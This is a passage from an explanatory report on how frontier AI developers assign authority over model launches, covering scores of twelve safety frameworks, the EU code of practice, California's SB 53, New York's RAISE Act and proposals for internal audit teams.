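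The November delay shows that Anthropic can hold a model for much longer than ten days when its chief executive wants to. The officer's veto would matter most if Amodei wanted to launch and Kaplan refused, and there is no public record of that happening. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they may be able to find out whether the officer has ever withheld approval. In January, the company will have to decide whether it has made enough progress to start training, and its policy appears to require the officer to approve that decision. Anthropic could publish whether he did and what evidence persuaded him.

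## What safety policies and laws say about who decides

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that only Anthropic's described in any detail a dedicated executive risk officer, which Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Officer. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union has a voluntary code that covers much of the same ground. But a developer can describe its committees at length without making clear who approves a launch.

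### Scoring twelve frameworks

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, the twelve developers had promised to publish frameworks. Stelling and colleagues judged each one against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice, 25% for limited information, 50% for a reasonable account with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with only minor gaps, and 90% or 100% for excellent or exemplary treatment. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

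The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, which is the average of its area scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%.

The median governance score was 20%, but a framework that combined the best existing passage on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, the widest such gap in any area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers could copy older industries by using risk officers, board committees and auditors, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, most developers could improve their governance sections fairly easily.

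| Governance practice | Highest score | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Naming who owns risks | Microsoft, 75% | Anthropic and NVIDIA 50%, seven at 10% or below |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Median 0% |
| Risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Median 0% |
| Advisory committee | OpenAI, 90% | Meta and Naver 25% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, the rest 10% or below |
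| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven of the twelve at 0% |
| Procedure for deciding whether to proceed | Six developers, 75% | Only xAI and Cohere below 50% |

Even Anthropic lost marks on the risk officer because its framework didn't make clear whether the officer made decisions or only challenged them. Microsoft did well on ownership because its framework gives senior executives authority over risks, although they can delegate launch decisions.

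The last row of the table can be consistent with one of the paper's main conclusions, that it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto, although the two seem to conflict. A framework may specify which tests come first, who writes the report and which leaders read it, but not whose view prevails if the leaders disagree.

The scores also involve judgement. Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others reviewed it, and the paper includes the reasoning behind all 780 scores. SaferAI, the research organisation behind the assessment, had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third overall. The paper discloses SaferAI's help, and readers can check the G42 scores against the quoted passages.

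### What the scores can't measure

The scores measure developers' written policies, not their practice. OpenAI had employed a head of Preparedness for much of the previous two years, but it scored 0% for an executive risk officer because its framework gave that post no defined role. A developer could also score well for a post that exists only on paper.

Google DeepMind's governance score of 12% is another example. Version 2.0 of its framework named three councils that could review decisions. Version 3.0 replaced their names with an "appropriate governance function", and DeepMind lost marks. The councils may have kept working as before, but an outsider trying to find out who approved a model no longer has their names to start from.

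Developers can also break their written promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. And because the criteria test whether a process exists, a company could score well for hiring outside auditors who know little about AI.

Several of the frameworks have changed since the assessment, so the scores are best read as a record of 2025. Anthropic was scored on version 2.2, from May 2025. It has since dropped its promise to pause, so its score of 50% on halting development is probably too high now, but it has kept the officer. Microsoft published a new version in 2026, and OpenAI was preparing one in August of that year. DeepMind and xAI changed theirs while the research was under way. In August 2025, xAI changed several firm commitments to things it "may" do, including having outsiders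 test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and DeepMind, whereas Anthropic explained its changes at length.

### Four responsibilities in the EU code

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission (2025) published a code of practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as the default way to demonstrate compliance. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to show regulators another way that it meets the duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according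 to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The code's eighth commitment is about who does what. Signatories must clearly define four responsibilities for systemic risk and assign them across the organisation.

| Responsibility | Who the code suggests | In the launch example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or independent council | The board's risk committee asks how the company handles ambiguous tests |
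| Ownership | Executives who run research or product | The heads of research and product manage the hacking risk and respond to any incident |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer or a vice president for the safety framework | The risk officer assesses the result and argues for the ten-day rerun |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or head of internal audit | Internal audit checks whether staff ran the required tests and gave the board accurate results |

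This is essentially the three lines scheme with the board above it, so a developer that treated a risk officer as the owner of all AI risk would depart from the suggested arrangement.

The code also discourages dual roles. Under one of its four suggested arrangements, the executive responsible for monitoring must not also run research, product development or any other core activity that may create systemic risk. A company that adopts all four is presumed to have met the commitment, and one that doesn't must show that its own arrangement is good enough. Smaller companies can combine the roles.

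This could be awkward for two of the largest developers. If Anthropic relied on its Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, for monitoring, it would lose the presumption because he is also chief science officer. OpenAI would have the same problem if it relied on Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety teams. Either company could solve the problem on paper by classing that person as an owner of the risk and giving the monitoring to someone else, but the change would be worthwhile only if the new monitor had real access to the research.

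Signatories must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team get the computing power it was promised. But the code sets no amounts, so a team and its chief executive could still disagree about what is enough.

### What the EU code requires before a release

Under the code, a company may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests, including tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do. In the launch example, the ambiguous hacking result would therefore count against the launch until someone resolved it, which gives the risk officer a good argument for the ten-day rerun.

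The company must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe how the company decided to proceed. It is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days later, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons.

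Regulators therefore get an account of the decision around the time of launch, too late to influence it. The public may get less, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Someone harmed by a model might never learn how the company decided to release it, even if the AI Office has a full explanation.

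### California and New York

California's law, known as SB 53, applies most of its duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers internal governance in two short clauses. A large developer must describe in its published framework how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the governance practices that ensure it carries out its processes. The law doesn't divide responsibilities as the EU code does, and it doesn't prohibit dual roles.

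The framework matters because a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). For the smallest company covered, each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

The penalty gives companies a reason to promise less, because those that specify who decides are the easiest to penalize. A company that writes "the chief risk officer must approve every launch" breaks its framework the first time it launches without that approval. If it writes instead that senior leaders will consider the relevant evidence, it is hard to imagine a launch that would break the promise.

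Other parts of the law have the opposite effect. Under AGORA's text, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues found at xAI and DeepMind came before the law took effect. Similar changes would now need a public explanation if they were material. The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules make it harder for a company to drop a promise quietly, but they don't require it to make that promise.

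New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the new version closely tracks California's SB 53 in many respects. Davis Polk describes both laws as requiring published frameworks with details about internal governance.

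New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. An earlier version of the New York bill would have required third-party audits, but an amendment removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Such an audit might have tested whether the people described in a developer's framework really make the decisions.

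The choice of regulator could matter more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write and enforce rules under the RAISE Act. The department already requires a bank's chief executive and security chief to both sign the bank's annual cybersecurity notice, so it has experience assigning duties to particular executives. It may not choose to do so for AI developers, and a company could challenge a rule that went well beyond the Act.

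### Named individuals and enforcement

| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | Assign four responsibilities across the company | Publish governance practices and follow them | Publish details of governance, much as in California |
| Duty to name the person who approves releases | No | No | None in the law firms' accounts |
| In force | AI Act duties since August 2025; the code is voluntary | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
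| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a named individual. A company that wants the presumption of compliance must give the monitoring job, which is different from approving a launch, to at least one member of its top management. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework, which must describe how the company allocates responsibility. But unlike a British bank, the company doesn't need the regulator's approval for the appointment, and it doesn't have to publish the person's name.

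By December 2026, the legal duties in Europe and California were in force, but New York's were still a few weeks away. The AI Act allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In California, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to check whether they can use their existing governance documents to comply, which suggests that some will need to change little.

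All these penalties fall on the company. An executive who approves a reckless launch might lose a bonus or a job, but none of the three regimes provides for fining that person. British regulators, by contrast, can fine a bank's senior managers.

### The case for internal audit

One proposal for making written policies more reliable is to have someone inside the company check whether colleagues follow them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI developers need a permanent internal audit team that reports to the board, which is the third line of the three lines scheme. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention such a team.

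Schuett thinks auditors could help by finding practices that don't work, giving the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. In the launch example, without an auditor, the board might hear about the hacking test only from the executives who want to launch. An auditor who had seen the test report could tell directors that the result was ambiguous and that nobody had rerun the test.

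Studies of other companies give some support for internal audit. Schuett cites research that links it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, and a 2012 study that found audits of computer systems can improve information security. As with bank risk officers, the link with better results may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The fraud findings may also not apply to AI, because fraud is easier to define than a dangerous capability that nobody has seen before.

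Schuett acknowledges that audits have important limits. They slow work on the model, because staff have to answer questions and produce documents. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for example by influencing their budgets or careers, which gives the board false reassurance. Auditors must also be able to recognise bad practices, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

### How an audit team might work

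*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes practical choices for carrying out the proposal. A team could audit the model itself, the systems around it, or the company's governance.

An audit of the model would check whether the hacking test measures what the model can do. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs rare expertise, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as people discover new ways to misuse models. An audit of the surrounding systems would examine access controls, monitoring and incident response. It might find gaps such as OpenAI's failure to monitor all the tests in which its models could use tools. A governance audit would examine who has the right to decide, how staff escalate concerns and whether the board's oversight works. Gomez and colleagues rate this kind lowest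 for cost and friction, and its findings stay valid longest because decision rights change less often than models do. Its low cost doesn't make it valuable, though, and a company could use a good result to avoid harder questions about its tests.

Every kind of audit is difficult to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, a company that audits once a year would release about three models between audits. Quarterly audits would roughly keep up, but would take more of the safety team's time. The paper suggests auditing different risks at different frequencies.

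Outside auditors are less likely to be captured by the company, but giving them technical information makes leaks more likely. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company work with outside specialists and decide how much information each specialist sees. This would give the chief audit executive much of the power over the audit, so it would matter a great deal whether the board or the chief executive could dismiss that person.

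As drafted in July 2026, a federal bill, *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would instead rely on licensed independent bodies to assess the frameworks and governance practices of very large developers. Licensing would make it easier to hold the assessors to a standard, but they would still depend on the company to show them who made a decision.

### What experts agreed on

Experts broadly supported these measures before any of the laws existed. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. It asked whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI developers should do, including having a chief risk officer, a board risk committee and an internal audit team. On average, respondents agreed with every statement, and 98% supported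 assessing risks before deployment and having third parties audit models.

The survey is good evidence that many specialists support having a risk officer. It is much weaker evidence about what a company should do first, because respondents who agreed with 50 proposals didn't have to choose between them. The respondents also lacked experience of some of these posts, since few AI developers had them. The bank studies suggest that a requirement can sound reasonable and still have little measurable effect. Even so, the criteria Stelling and colleagues used overlap with many of the practices in the survey, so a low score at least means that a framework leaves out things many specialists wanted.

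### A launch that nobody approved

A company could probably satisfy nearly all of these written duties without giving anyone clear ownership of the release decision. For example, a developer could adopt every arrangement suggested in the EU code, with a board risk committee, heads of research and product who own the risks, a vice president who monitors them, and an internal audit team that reports to the board. Its framework could also have senior leaders review the evidence before each launch.

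The ambiguous hacking result comes in a week before the launch, and the vice president recommends the ten-day rerun. The head of research thinks the model is probably safe but considers the launch date product's decision. The head of product assumes that research has cleared the model. The board committee will not meet for another month. The senior leaders discuss the result for a few minutes, and the launch goes ahead because nobody objects strongly enough to stop it.

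In California, the company has probably kept its promise, because its leaders reviewed the evidence. In Europe, it must have determined that the risk was acceptable, but it could record this as a collective judgement and describe the meeting in its report. All four responsibilities are assigned, but a gap remains because owning a risk is different from having the right to decide on a launch, and the code lets two executives share ownership without settling who prevails if they disagree.

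The AI Office would have grounds to object. Signatories promise to define responsibilities clearly and to interpret the code in light of its purpose, and they must keep records of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a decision nobody remembers making was not a proper determination of risk. A company that relied on vague wording would therefore take a bigger legal risk in Europe than in California. But the regulator would most likely raise the problem after the launch, and only if it read the report closely.

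The assessment of the twelve frameworks doesn't directly test for this weakness. OpenAI scored 0% for a risk officer but makes one person responsible for the final decision. Anthropic scored 75% but doesn't settle what happens if its chief executive and risk officer disagree. An internal auditor could check for this weakness at any company by picking a few past launches and asking each senior executive separately who approved them.
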